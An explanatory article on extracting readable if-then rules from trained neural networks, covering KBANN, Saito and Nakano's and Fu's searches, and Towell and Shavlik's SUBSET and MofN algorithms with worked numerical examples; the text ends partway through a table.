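# Subset and M-of-N Rule Extraction from Trained Neural Networks

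## How a network unit can be read as a rule

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read. A typical neural network consists of simple processing elements, called units, joined by weighted links. Input units hold the features of an example, output units give its classification, and hidden units lie in between. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the correct labels on a set of examples. SUBSET and MofN are extraction algorithms that Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin, published in the early 1990s. Both work through a network one unit at a time and rely on the fact that a unit, under the right conditions, computes the same thing as a logical rule.

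Around 1990, at the tail end of the expert-systems era (Mooney and Shavlik, 2021, *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*), there were two common ways to build a classifier, and both had serious defects. Experts could write the rules by hand, which gave a readable program, but complete and correct rules were very hard to write. The alternative was to learn from examples. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, reviewed comparisons in which neural networks were at least about as accurate as decision trees, even on symbolic tasks. But what a network had learned was encoded in many real-valued numbers. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, called the trained network a "black box" because people could not easily trust it on a real problem and could hardly transfer its knowledge to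 any other kind of program. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, added that a readable version could help scientific discovery, since a network may pick up a relationship in the data that no one had noticed. Rule extraction was meant to produce readable rules that kept the network's accuracy.

### From a weighted sum to true or false

A unit adds up its weighted inputs and turns the sum into an activation, a number between 0 and 1. In the notation of Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, with a slope $s$ added from their 1993 article, the two steps for unit $i$ are

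$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j \qquad\qquad a_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\text{net}_i-\theta_i)}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of a unit $j$ that feeds into unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the link between them, and $\theta_i$ is the bias, the amount that the weighted input must exceed for the unit to be on. The right-hand formula is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. When the weighted input equals the bias, the activation is 0.5. The activation rises towards 1 above the bias and falls towards 0 below it. The slope $s$, normally 1, controls how quickly this happens.

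| Weighted input minus bias | Activation, $s = 1$ | Activation, $s = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |

The activation lies between 0.1 and 0.9 only when the weighted input is within $\ln 9 / s$ of the bias, which is about 2.2 when $s = 1$ and about 0.44 when $s = 5$. A steeper curve therefore produces ambiguous activations for fewer inputs. In the limit, the curve becomes a step function, with the unit off below the bias and on above it.

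Now suppose every unit feeding into unit $i$ is either on (activation 1) or off (activation 0), so each link contributes either its full weight or nothing. With $n$ incoming links there are $2^n$ possible input patterns, and each gives a sum that is either above or below the bias. A truth table with $2^n$ rows, or 128 for a unit with seven inputs, can therefore describe the unit's whole behaviour. This table defines a Boolean function, which if-then rules can express exactly.

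The signs of the weights reveal part of the table. Activations are never negative, so a positively weighted link can only push the unit towards "on", and a negatively weighted one can only push it towards "off". In a rule for when the unit is on, positively weighted inputs therefore appear unchanged and negatively weighted inputs appear with a "not".

### Conjunctive rules and M-of-N rules

A rule has antecedents, the conditions in its "if" part, and a consequent, which is what it concludes. Each antecedent here is a literal, meaning a true-or-false feature or its negation. A conjunctive rule fires only when all its antecedents are true: "if A and C then Z". An M-of-N rule lists N antecedents and fires when at least M of them are true. (Towell and Shavlik's first paper on the subject has the two letters the other way round and speaks of "N of M".)

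An example from Shavlik shows where M-of-N rules come from. After some simplification, unit Z has three incoming links, from A, C and F, each with weight 6.1, and a bias of 11. The weighted input is 6.1 with one input on, 12.2 with two and 18.3 with all three, so it exceeds the bias when at least two are on. Because the weights are equal, it doesn't matter which two, and the unit computes the rule "if 2 of {A, C, F} then Z".

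Changing only the bias turns the same unit into other familiar rules:

| Bias of Z | Inputs that must be on | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 6.1 | at least 1 | A or C or F |
| between 6.1 and 12.2 | at least 2 | 2 of {A, C, F} |
| between 12.2 and 18.3 | all 3 | A and C and F |

A unit with N links of equal positive weight $w$ and a bias between $(M-1)w$ and $Mw$ acts as an M-of-N rule. The rule is a conjunction ("and") when M = N and a disjunction ("or") when M = 1, so a method that looks for M-of-N rules can still find both.

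M-of-N rules are more concise than conjunctive rules. The 2-of-3 rule for Z would take three conjunctive rules (A and C, A and F, C and F), and a 5-of-10 rule would take 252. The two forms are logically equivalent, but hardly anyone reading the 252 rules would notice that they simply require at least five of the ten conditions to hold.

Three measures recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of examples that a model or rule set classifies correctly, normally measured on examples held out from training. Fidelity is the share of examples on which the extracted rules and the network give the same answer. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand a rule set, and researchers usually approximate it by counting rules and antecedents.

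A rule set's fidelity, or how often it agrees with the network, is easy to confuse with its accuracy, or how often it is right. If a network classifies 90 of 100 examples correctly in a two-class problem and the rules agree with it on 90, the rules' accuracy depends on where the ten disagreements fall. The rules are right on all 100 examples if the disagreements are the network's ten errors, but on only 80 if the network was right on all ten. There is also a tradeoff between fidelity and comprehensibility. A rule that copied every weight of a unit into one long weighted condition would reproduce the unit perfectly but be no easier to understand.

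### KBANN: building a network out of rules

Towell and Shavlik designed their extraction methods for knowledge-based networks, which are built from rules. A procedure called KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) builds such a network from a domain theory, a set of roughly correct rules about a task written before any training. KBANN translates these rules into the network's layout and starting weights, whereas an ordinary network starts from random weights. Training on examples then corrects the rules in their network form, and extraction, the last step, converts the trained network back into improved rules.

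When rules are translated into a network, facts about an example become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, final conclusions become output units, and the dependencies among them become heavily weighted links. The rules cannot contain variables ("for every x"), and no conclusion can depend on itself, either directly or through other rules.

Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, illustrate the procedure with a small invented domain theory, which also appears in Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, from the same year:

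- A if B and C
- B if not H
- B if (not F) and G
- C if I and J

Two rules conclude B, so KBANN adds a hidden unit for each. Unit X stands for "not H", unit Y stands for "(not F) and G", and B becomes "X or Y". In the 1994 paper, each plain antecedent of a conjunctive rule gets a link of weight $\omega$, each negated antecedent gets $-\omega$, and the bias is $(P-\tfrac{1}{2})\omega$, where $P$ is the number of plain antecedents. For an "or", each link gets $\omega$ and the bias is $\omega/2$. Towell and Shavlik usually set $\omega = 4$, which they found worked well in practice. With this value, the example has the following weights and biases.

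| Unit | Rule | Weights on stated links | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | not H | H: −4 | −2 |
| Y | (not F) and G | F: −4, G: 4 | 2 |
| B | X or Y | X: 4, Y: 4 | 2 |
| C | I and J | I: 4, J: 4 | 6 |
| A | B and C | B: 4, C: 4 | 6 |

Unit C is on exactly when I and J are both true. With both on, the weighted input is 8, which is above the bias of 6. With only one on, the input is 4, and with neither on, it is 0, so C is off in both cases.

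Unit Y has a negated antecedent. With G on and F off, the weighted input is 4, which exceeds the bias of 2. With both on, the two weights cancel and the input is 0. It is also 0 with both off, and −4 with F on and G off. The input therefore exceeds the bias only when G is on and F is off, as the rule states.

The formula for "and" works for any number of antecedents. When the whole rule is satisfied, the weighted input is $P\omega$. If a plain antecedent is missing or a negated one is present, the input is at most $(P-1)\omega$. The bias is halfway between these two values, so the input is always above or below it by at least $\omega/2$, which is 2 when $\omega = 4$. The bias for "or" is halfway between 0 and $\omega$ for the same reason.

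The translation fails without the extra units X and Y. Suppose KBANN connected F, G and H directly to B with weights of −4, 4 and −4. With only F on, the sum is −4, and B should be on because H is off. With only H on, the sum is also −4, but B should be off. Because the sums are equal, no bias can give B the correct value in both cases.

Unequal weights would let a single unit represent that small case, but for some other rules no weights will work. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a conclusion that follows either from antecedents 1, 2 and 3 together or from 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. A single unit would have to be on for {1, 2, 3} and for {4, 5, 6, 7}, so the weights of all seven links would have to add up to more than twice the bias. It would also have to stay off for {1, 3, 4, 7} and for {2, 5, 6}, so the same weights would have to add up to no more than twice the bias. These requirements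 contradict each other, so although a single unit can represent many true-or-false functions, this one needs a hidden layer.

#### The links that the rules do not mention

KBANN also adds input features that the domain theory leaves out, hidden units if the user asks for them, and links between neighbouring levels of the network. Without these additions, training could adjust the stated rules but would have difficulty adding to them. A unit's level is the length of the longest path from it down to an input. In the example, X, Y and C are at level 1, B is at level 2 and A is at level 3. Unit X therefore receives links from F, G, I and J as well as from H, and B receives one from C. The added links start with a weight of zero. KBANN then adds a small random number to every weight and bias, too small to affect any answer but large enough to keep identical units from changing in the same way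 during training.

Backpropagation trains the network by working backwards from the error at the outputs to find how each weight should change. During training, a link whose weight started near zero may grow into a new antecedent, and the link for a stated antecedent may shrink until that antecedent has almost no effect.

Networks built this way start out with confident answers that may be wrong, and the usual squared error barely corrects the worst mistakes. Under squared error, the correction to an output unit is proportional to $(a-d)\,a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the unit's activation and $d$ is the correct answer. If the unit gives 0.99 and the correct answer is 0, this product is about 0.01. Towell and Shavlik instead used the cross-entropy error, which makes the correction proportional to $a-d$, or 0.99 in this example.

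The domain theory need only be roughly right, though KBANN is better at discarding false information than at finding what the theory lacks. In experiments by Towell that Shavlik summarises, spurious antecedents could lengthen the rules by up to 50% before the knowledge-based network lost its advantage over an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Missing antecedents did more damage, and the advantage disappeared once more than about a quarter of them had been deleted.

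### What extraction has to assume

The rules in a knowledge-based network are already known before training, so there is no need to extract them. Training then changes the weights from their initial values of 4, −4 and nearly 0 to whatever values reduced the error. To read rules from the trained weights, Towell and Shavlik assumed that the network's units are nearly always either on or off, and that training has not changed what each unit stands for.

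Reading a unit as a Boolean function requires assuming that it is either on or off, and the small example shows that this is only an approximation. Let I and J be on and everything else off. The rules conclude B (because H is off), C, and therefore A. In the network with $s = 1$, unit X's input exceeds its bias by 2, which gives an activation of 0.88. Unit C also reaches 0.88. Unit Y, which should be off, has an activation of 0.12, and B reaches 0.88. Unit A then receives 4 × 0.88 + 4 × 0.88, about 7.05, instead of the ideal 8, so its activation is 0.74, which is still above 0.5 but well below 1.

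With longer rules the shortfall can change the answer. A conjunction of five hidden units, each at 0.88, would receive 17.6 against a bias of 18 and stay off even though all five of its antecedents were true. (A conjunction of input features has no such problem, because in these examples the inputs are exactly 0 or 1.)

A steeper curve solves this problem. With $s = 5$, unit A in the example outputs more than 0.9999. Towell and Shavlik therefore did not consider the assumption particularly restrictive. Towell and colleagues found that it almost always held after training for units that came from the domain theory. It was less reliable for hidden units added with small random weights, and for those they sometimes had to steepen the curve gradually during training.

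Even when every unit is either fully on or fully off, one source of error remains, because extracted rules usually omit links with small weights, and these weights add up. In a newly built network the margin around the bias is 2, so twenty omitted links of weight 0.1 could cancel it if they all carried a signal at once. The rules would then treat a unit as off when it is on in the network, or the reverse. Towell and Shavlik attributed most differences between the rules and the network to this cumulative effect.

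The assumption about meaning is that a unit still represents roughly the same thing after training. A unit is named "B" because a person wrote rules about B. If the trained unit still responds to roughly the same thing, an extracted rule such as "A if B and C" can keep the names from the domain theory, and an expert can compare the new rule with the old one. If the unit now responds to some other feature of the data, the rule may still describe the network's arithmetic correctly, but the name will mislead readers. A failure of the on-or-off assumption mainly reduces fidelity, whereas a change in meaning reduces comprehensibility in a way that counting rules or antecedents will not detect.

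The early evidence on this point was informal. Towell and Shavlik looked at their trained networks and reported that the units' meanings were usually quite stable, but noted that earlier work by Richard Sutton suggested this may not be true in general. They also said that drift is likely when the domain theory lacks a term that the task requires, because training tends to change an existing unit to represent the missing term. Later researchers found more reasons to doubt both assumptions.

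Where the assumptions hold, the problem is much smaller because the activations drop out, leaving only the weights and biases. The task is then to find, for each hidden and output unit, the combinations of incoming links whose weights guarantee that the unit's total input exceeds its bias, whatever signals arrive on the other links.

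## Searching for subsets of weights, 1988 to 1993

Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano described one of the first rule-extraction methods in *Medical Diagnostic Expert System Based on PDP Model* (1988). (PDP, parallel distributed processing, was a common name for neural networks at the time.) They had no domain theory to name the hidden units, so they looked for rules that led directly from the inputs to an output. Their program proposed conjunctive rules and tested each one by running the network, without examining its weights.

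### Testing rules on the whole network

Craven describes the search as breadth-first, meaning that the program tried short rules before longer ones. Saito and Nakano kept the search manageable by setting separate limits on the number of plain and negated antecedents in a rule, and by considering only combinations of literals that occurred in the training set. If no patient in the training data had both a fever and a rash, the program never tried a rule that required both. This saved time, but the rules could not show how the network would treat a patient with both.

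To test a rule, the program ran the network twice. In the first run it switched on the inputs that the rule required to be true and switched off all the others. In the second run it also switched on the inputs that the rule required to be false. It accepted the rule if the network output the rule's class in the first run but not in the second.

This test can accept rules that are too general, which fire on examples that the network would classify differently. Suppose a single output unit has a weight of 6 from $x_1$, weights of −4 from $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, and a bias of 4. With only $x_1$ on, the weighted input is 6 and the unit is on. If any of the other three inputs is also on, the weighted input is at most 2 and the unit is off. The correct rule is therefore "$x_1$ and not $x_2$ and not $x_3$ and not $x_4$".

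If the cap allows only two negated antecedents, the program cannot generate that rule, but it can generate "$x_1$ and not $x_2$ and not $x_3$". This rule passes because the unit is on in the first run, where the weighted input is 6, and off in the second, where it is 6 − 4 − 4 = −2. Yet when $x_1$ and $x_4$ are both on, the rule fires even though the unit is off.

Craven attributes the error to the cap on negated antecedents. A higher cap would let the program find the correct rule, but the test would still be unsound. Both runs leave $x_4$ off, so they cannot show its effect. The even shorter rule "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" would also pass, whatever the cap.

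Stephen Gallant's 1993 method, which Craven also reviews, limits the depth of the search in a similar way but uses a stricter test. The test fixes only the inputs that the rule mentions, lets the others take any allowed value, and computes the range of possible activations in each later layer. In the example, $x_4$ may be on or off, so the weighted input could be 2, which is below the bias, or 6, which is above it. Gallant's test therefore rejects the rule.

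Gallant's test never accepts a wrong rule, but it can reject a correct one if the network has hidden units. The test treats the hidden units as independent, so it allows for combinations of activations that no input could produce. The program may then produce a rule with more antecedents than necessary.

Saito and Nakano's output was hard to use even though the rules were short. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano limited rules to four antecedents and still extracted more than 400 for just one of the network's 23 output units. At that rate, the whole network would need over 9,000 rules. Towell and Shavlik thought the method potentially useful for understanding networks but warned that it might "drown researchers in a sea of rules".

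### Searching one unit at a time

LiMin Fu's KT algorithm applied the search to individual units instead. In *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991), Fu presented it as an efficient way to get rules from a trained (or "adapted") network with one or more layers. Searching one unit at a time is easier in two ways.

For a single unit, the sign of each weight determines which literal to try, the input or its negation. Towell and Shavlik credit Fu with using this fact to reduce the search. In a whole network, an input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another, so a search has to try both literals.

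Second, checking a rule takes only addition. For a rule that gives conditions for the unit to be on, the worst case is that every unmentioned input with a positive weight is off and every unmentioned input with a negative weight is on. If the weighted input still exceeds the bias in that case, the rule is valid. The check doesn't require running the network or propagating ranges of activations.

These simplifications assume that hidden units are either on or off, and Fu used steep activation curves, which bring the units closer to that behavior. Like Saito and Nakano, Fu limited the depth of the search. The algorithm produced confirming rules, which give conditions under which a conclusion holds, and disconfirming rules, which give conditions under which it does not. Fu reported using the algorithm successfully to detect wind shear, a sudden change in wind that is dangerous to aircraft, from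 infrared sensor data.

Searching unit by unit makes the extracted rules harder to read, because the rules for an output unit now refer to hidden units. Fu, like Saito and Nakano, worked with ordinary networks, whose hidden units have no names from a domain theory.

### The steps of SUBSET

Towell and Shavlik used "subset" as a general name for methods that look for sets of incoming weights that together exceed a unit's bias. They considered Saito and Nakano's method and Fu's method fundamentally similar to their own version, SUBSET, but they wrote their own implementation and controlled the size of the search differently.

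They thought that capping the number of antecedents in a rule was a poor way to limit the search. A cap that balances the number of rules against their fidelity on one task may be wrong for another, and some tasks need long rules. For one of their two DNA tasks, they judged from the initial rules that even the smallest safe cap could require the program to consider more than 100,000 sets of links. They therefore limited how many rules the program could find instead of how long the rules could be.

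SUBSET handles positive and negative weights in separate searches. For each hidden and output unit, it carries out these steps:

1. Search the positively weighted links for up to $\beta_p$ subsets whose weights add up to more than the bias. Call each of these a positive subset.
2. For each positive subset, subtract the bias from the sum of its weights to get the surplus. Then search the negatively weighted links for up to $\beta_n$ minimal subsets whose combined weight, ignoring the minus signs, is greater than the surplus. Each of these negative subsets is enough to cancel the surplus, and none contains a link that it could do without.
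3. Create a new predicate, Z, which appears nowhere else in the rules. For each negative subset, write the rule "if all of these inputs are on, then Z".
4. Write the rule "if all the inputs in the positive subset are on, and not Z, then the unit is on".

Both searches use branch and bound, which abandons a line of search as soon as it is clear that no extension of it can succeed. For instance, they do not extend a partial set if it could not exceed the bias even after adding every link still available.

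SUBSET uses the predicate Z because a negative subset may contain several links. If D and E cancel the surplus only when both are on, the unit's rule must require at least one of them to be off, which puts an "or" inside a conjunctive rule. To avoid this, SUBSET writes a separate rule, "if D and E then Z", and puts "not Z" in the main rule. Z has no meaning in the domain theory and only indicates that something is cancelling the surplus. Each positive subset has its own surplus, so each gets its own Z.

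Each positive subset produces one main rule and at most $\beta_n$ rules for its Z, so a unit can have at most $\beta_p(1+\beta_n)$ rules. For example, the maximum is 60 when $\beta_p = 10$ and $\beta_n = 5$.

If the limit $\beta_p$ is too low, the program misses some of the ways the unit can be on, and the rules fire too rarely. If the limit $\beta_n$ is too low, it misses some of the ways negative inputs can cancel the surplus, and the rules fire too often. Both errors can occur in the same unit, so the direction of the overall error is hard to predict from the settings.

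### SUBSET on a unit with five inputs

A small unit from Craven's thesis illustrates the procedure. Its inputs $x_1$ to $x_5$ are either on or off, their weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is 9.

The positively weighted links are those from $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. No single weight exceeds 9, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ together reach only 8. Three subsets exceed the bias:

| Positive subset | Sum of weights | Surplus | Negative subset | Resulting rule |
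|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 10 | 1 | $x_5$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$ |
| $x_1$, $x_3$ | 10 | 1 | $x_5$ | $x_1$ and $x_3$ and not $x_5$ |
| $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 14 | 5 | none | $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ |

SUBSET would write the first row in full as two rules, "if $x_5$ then Z" and "if $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not Z then the unit is on". The table replaces Z with its only condition, $x_5$. In the last row, $x_5$ can subtract only 4 from the surplus of 5, so the rule needs no Z.

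The last row also shows why step 1 cannot keep only minimal positive subsets, as step 2 does for negative ones. The set $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ contains both of the smaller sets, but it is still needed when $x_5$ is on. In that case neither smaller set is sufficient, because the weighted input is only 10 − 4 = 6, while all three inputs together give 14 − 4 = 10, which exceeds the bias.

The rules should be valid and as general as possible, so that no antecedent can be dropped. For example, "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$" guarantees a weighted input of 10. The remaining inputs, $x_3$ and $x_4$, can add between 0 and 4, so the total always exceeds 9. All three antecedents are necessary, because the total could fall to 6 without the condition on $x_5$, to 6 without $x_2$, and to 4 without $x_1$.

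Negating $x_5$ makes the pattern in the weights easier to see. An input with a weight of −4 has the same effect as a constant −4 plus a weight of 4 on its negation. The constant can move to the other side of the comparison, where it raises the bias from 9 to 13. The unit is then on when

$$6x_1 + 4x_2 + 4x_3 + 4(1-x_5) > 13$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the input is on and 0 if it is off. Without $x_1$, the left-hand side is at most 12, so $x_1$ must be on. It contributes 6, which leaves more than 7 to come from three terms worth 4 each, and any two of them will do. The three conjunctive rules therefore amount to a single condition:

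"$x_1$ and 2 of {$x_2$, $x_3$, not $x_5$}".

The same inequality gives disconfirming rules, which Fu's algorithm also looks for. The unit must be off if $x_1$ is off, or if at least two of the other three terms are 0. The conjunctive rules for "off" are "not $x_1$", "not $x_2$ and not $x_3$", "not $x_2$ and $x_5$", and "not $x_3$ and $x_5$". Together, the confirming and disconfirming rules cover all 32 input patterns, with the unit on for 8 and off for 24.

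### How the number of candidates grows

The five-input unit is small enough to work through by hand, but the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In a conjunctive rule over $n$ true-or-false features, each feature can appear unchanged, appear negated, or not appear at all, which gives $3^n$ candidate rules. The sign of each weight rules out either the unchanged or the negated form of its feature, which reduces the total to $2^n$, or from 243 to 32 in the example.

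Ordering the literals by the size of their weights saves more work. In the inequality above, the largest weight is 6, which does not exceed 13, so no rule with one antecedent can be valid. The two largest weights add up to only 10, so no rule with two antecedents can be valid either. The program can therefore rule out all 5 one-antecedent rules and all 10 two-antecedent rules with two checks.

Sethi and Yoo analysed this ordering in 1994. Craven gives their bound on the number of candidates that the search visits as

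$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}\;\frac{2^n}{n}\right)$$

The factor in front of $2^n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the total still grows exponentially. The table gives the value of the formula inside the bound for units of three sizes. Its last column gives the number of conjunctive rules needed to express "at least half of the $n$ inputs are on".

| Inputs, $n$ | All rules, $3^n$ | Using signs, $2^n$ | Also ordering by size | Rules for "at least half" |
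|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | about 260 | 252 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 1,048,576 | about 187,000 | 184,756 |
| 30 | about 206 trillion | about 1.1 billion | about 156 million | 155,117,520 |

The last two columns are close because a better search cannot shorten the answer. Written as conjunctive rules, a 10-of-20 rule needs one rule for every way of choosing ten conditions from twenty:

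$$\binom{20}{10} = \frac{20!}{10!\,10!} = 184{,}756$$

None of these rules is redundant. Each is the only one that fires when exactly its own ten conditions are true. Sperner's theorem, a classic result in combinatorics, implies that no unit with twenty inputs can need more conjunctive rules than this, so the 10-of-20 rule is the worst case. Yet a unit with twenty equal weights of 1 and a bias of 9.5 computes it. (Some later methods avoid the list by compiling a unit into a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests.)

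A cap on the number of antecedents makes the search feasible but can exclude every rule for such a unit. With twenty inputs, there are 87,441 candidates with at most four antecedents, or 6,196 if the program uses the weights' signs. But no four conditions are enough to switch on the 10-of-20 unit, so a valid search with this cap would return no rules, as if the unit were always off.

SUBSET's limit on the number of rules has a different effect. Suppose $\beta_p$ is 100 and the program finds 100 of the ten-input subsets. Each rule covers the 1,024 input patterns in which its ten conditions are true, so together the rules cover at most 102,400 of the 616,666 patterns that switch the unit on. The rules would give the wrong answer for at least five out of six of those patterns.

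Units in real networks do not usually have exactly equal weights, and many depend mainly on a few inputs, so their rule sets can be much shorter than the worst case. But the networks Towell and Shavlik studied were much larger than these examples. Their network for one DNA task had 228 input units, and a single unit with a link from each of them would have $2^{228}$ subsets of links, or about $4 \times 10^{68}$. In their 1991 paper, Towell and Shavlik accepted that an exhaustive search would reproduce the network's behaviour but called it impossible to implement. Heuristics made the search possible but reduced its accuracy.

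### SUBSET as a baseline

Towell and Shavlik included SUBSET in their experiments because it represented the state of the art in the published literature and because they needed a baseline for their new method, MofN. They openly called SUBSET a "straw man". Both algorithms extract rules from the same trained networks under the same assumptions, so a comparison between them mostly reflects how each one searches and what form its rules take.

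A weakness of the comparison is that it does not show how accurate a complete list of subsets would be, which nobody could compute for networks of this size. Towell and Shavlik cut the search short by choosing $\beta_p$ and $\beta_n$ to get rule sets of a reasonable size, about 300 rules for each DNA task, and noted that closer agreement with the network generally required many more. The comparison is still fair for a user who wants readable rules, since a much longer list would be of little use even if it were more accurate.

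SUBSET's main advantage is that its individual rules are easy to understand. A reader can check a rule such as "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$" against an example by looking at three features, without counting or using weights. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that single SUBSET rules were often easier to understand than single MofN rules. They also pointed out that many handwritten expert systems contained more than 300 rules, so sets of that size were potentially manageable.

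The trouble lies in reading the rules together. Towell and Shavlik published a shortened set that SUBSET had extracted from a network for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA that switch on the expression of a gene. Three of its rules conclude that a region called minus35 is present:

- minus35 if minus35b and minus35d
- minus35 if minus35a and minus35b
- minus35 if minus35a and minus35d

These are the three pairs that can be made from three conditions, so the rules mean "2 of {minus35a, minus35b, minus35d}". With only three rules, a reader may notice this. Another dozen rules in the same set, for a region called minus10, approximate a 3-of-7 rule, whose pattern is much harder to spot. A complete 3-of-7 rule would expand into 35 conjunctive rules, so the dozen omit some combinations. A reader cannot tell from the list whether the network treats a missing combination differently or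 the search never reached it.

An example in Towell and Shavlik's 1993 article shows how the repetition arises. Three links, from B, C and D, have the same positive weight, and a fourth, from E, has the negative of that weight. A simple breadth-first search finds five rules. Four each use three of the literals B, C, D and "not E", and the fifth uses all four. The program deletes the fifth because the shorter rules cover it. The remaining four rules are correct, but they make it hard to see that the four literals are interchangeable, which was plain from the weights. Towell and Shavlik rewrote the four rules as one, "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A".

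Repetition in SUBSET's output led Towell and Shavlik to MofN. If several links have nearly the same weight, a program can treat them as one weight cluster and count only how many are on. For twenty equal links, that means considering 21 possible counts instead of more than a million subsets.

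## The M-of-N method, 1991 to 1993

Towell and Shavlik first described MofN in 1991, under the name NofM, and gave a fuller account in 1993. The method searches for M-of-N rules directly, whereas SUBSET lists the combinations one by one.

Besides the repetition in SUBSET's output, two earlier sets of experiments supported this approach. *An Empirical Comparison of ID3 and Back-Propagation* (Fisher and McKusick, 1989) compared neural networks with ID3, a decision-tree learning algorithm. Towell and Shavlik cited it as evidence that networks are good at learning M-of-N concepts. Such concepts are awkward for a decision tree because it tests one feature at a time, so the number of true conditions has to be tracked separately on every branch. Murphy and Pazzani (1991) found that a preference for M-of-N concepts was useful in a variant of ID3.

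### Weight clusters

MofN assumes that antecedents form groups whose members are all equally important, so no antecedent has an importance of its own. Towell and Shavlik call these groups equivalence classes. In the network, each class is a weight cluster.

A newly built knowledge-based network matches this description almost perfectly, because all its weights are close to 4, −4 or 0. Training then moves each weight separately, so three weights that began at 4 might end at 3.9, 4.3 and 5.0. Towell and Shavlik found that backpropagation tends to leave the weights of these networks in loose clusters. Soft weight-sharing, a training method by Nowlan and Hinton, pulls weights closer together but does not make them equal. MofN tightens the clusters after training, which slightly alters the network.

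### The six steps

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Group the links into each hidden and output unit by weight, using a standard clustering method called the join algorithm. Each link starts as a cluster of its own. The program repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, and stops when no two are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace every weight in a cluster with the cluster's average.
3. Delete the clusters that have no significant effect on whether the unit is on. The program looks for them first by arithmetic and then by running the training examples.
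4. Freeze the remaining weights and retrain only the biases, using backpropagation. For this step, set the slope $s$ of the activation curve to 5 or more, so that the units behave almost like switches.
5. Write one rule for each unit. The rule multiplies the number of true antecedents in each cluster by the cluster's weight, and fires if the total exceeds the bias.
6. Remove the weights and the bias from the rule where possible, by working out which combinations of antecedents are sufficient. If this would replace one rule with more than five, keep the weighted rule.

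According to the abstract of Towell's thesis, *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks* (1991), extraction reduces the number of hidden units, the number of links, and the number of different weights a link can have. Averaging reduces the number of different weights, and elimination removes links. A hidden unit becomes unnecessary when elimination has removed all its outgoing links.

### A unit with seven links

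The 1991 paper illustrates the method with a unit Z that has seven incoming links and a bias of 10.9. Three of the weights are 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, and the other four are 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0.

The join algorithm first merges the links with identical weights. It then merges 6.0 with 6.2, and 1.0 with 1.2, because each pair differs by only 0.2. The two remaining clusters are about 5 apart, so clustering stops. Averaging gives the links from A, C and F a weight of 6.1 (rounded) and the links from B, D, E and G a weight of 1.1.

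The program next checks whether the small weights can ever matter. Shavlik shows that they cannot, by considering how many of A, C and F are on. For each number, the weighted input is lowest when all four inputs with small weights are off and highest when all four are on.

| Number of {A, C, F} on | Lowest weighted input | Highest weighted input | Unit Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | off |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | off |
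| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | on |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | on |

In each row, both values are on the same side of 10.9, so the small inputs never change whether the unit comes on. The program therefore deletes their cluster and does not need to retrain the bias. The weighted rule is "if 6.1 × (number true of {A, C, F}) > 10.9 then Z". At least two antecedents must be true to exceed the bias, so the final rule is "if 2 of {A, C, F} then Z".

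This rule matches both the original unit and the averaged one on all 128 input patterns. With the original weights, one large input and all four small ones give at most 6.2 + 4.4 = 10.6, while two large inputs alone give at least 12.0. Any bias between 10.6 and 12.0 would give the same result, including the 11 used in Shavlik's version of the example.

### Eliminating clusters with training examples

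With one more small link, the program could not have proved the small cluster irrelevant. Suppose a fifth link of weight 1.1 comes from an input H. If exactly one of A, C and F is on together with all five small inputs, the weighted input is 6.1 + 5.5 = 11.6, which exceeds the bias and switches the unit on. However, the small cluster changes the unit's output in only 3 of the 256 input patterns, one for each of A, C and F.

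Towell and Shavlik reported that arithmetic alone was enough to discard a cluster only in extreme cases, and that the program more often needed a heuristic. The program runs each training example through the clustered network and sets the input from one cluster at a time to zero. If this ever switches the receiving unit on or off, the program marks the cluster as necessary. It then deletes every unmarked cluster. In the example with H, it would delete the small cluster unless a training example contained one of the three critical patterns. With that cluster deleted, the rule would again be "2 of {A, C, F}", and it would give the wrong output for those three patterns.

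The heuristic makes the rules much shorter, but it makes them depend on the training data. It removes a cluster that matters only for unusual inputs if the training set contains none of those inputs. Saito and Nakano's program had a similar limitation.

### Rules with two clusters

When more than one cluster survives, the weighted rule is harder to read. Towell and Shavlik give this example from their 1993 article, in which A is on if

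$$5.1 \times \text{number true of }\{B, C, D, E\} \;+\; 3.5 \times \text{number true of }\{X, Y, Z\} \;>\; 10$$

Seven antecedents can be true or false in 128 ways, but only the two counts matter, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 cases to check. The table gives the weighted total for each, with the totals above 10 in bold.

| True in {B, C, D, E} | None of {X, Y, Z} | 1 of {X, Y, Z} | 2 of {X, Y, Z} | All 3 |
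|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | **10.5** |
| 1 | 5.1 | 8.6 | **12.1** | **15.6** |
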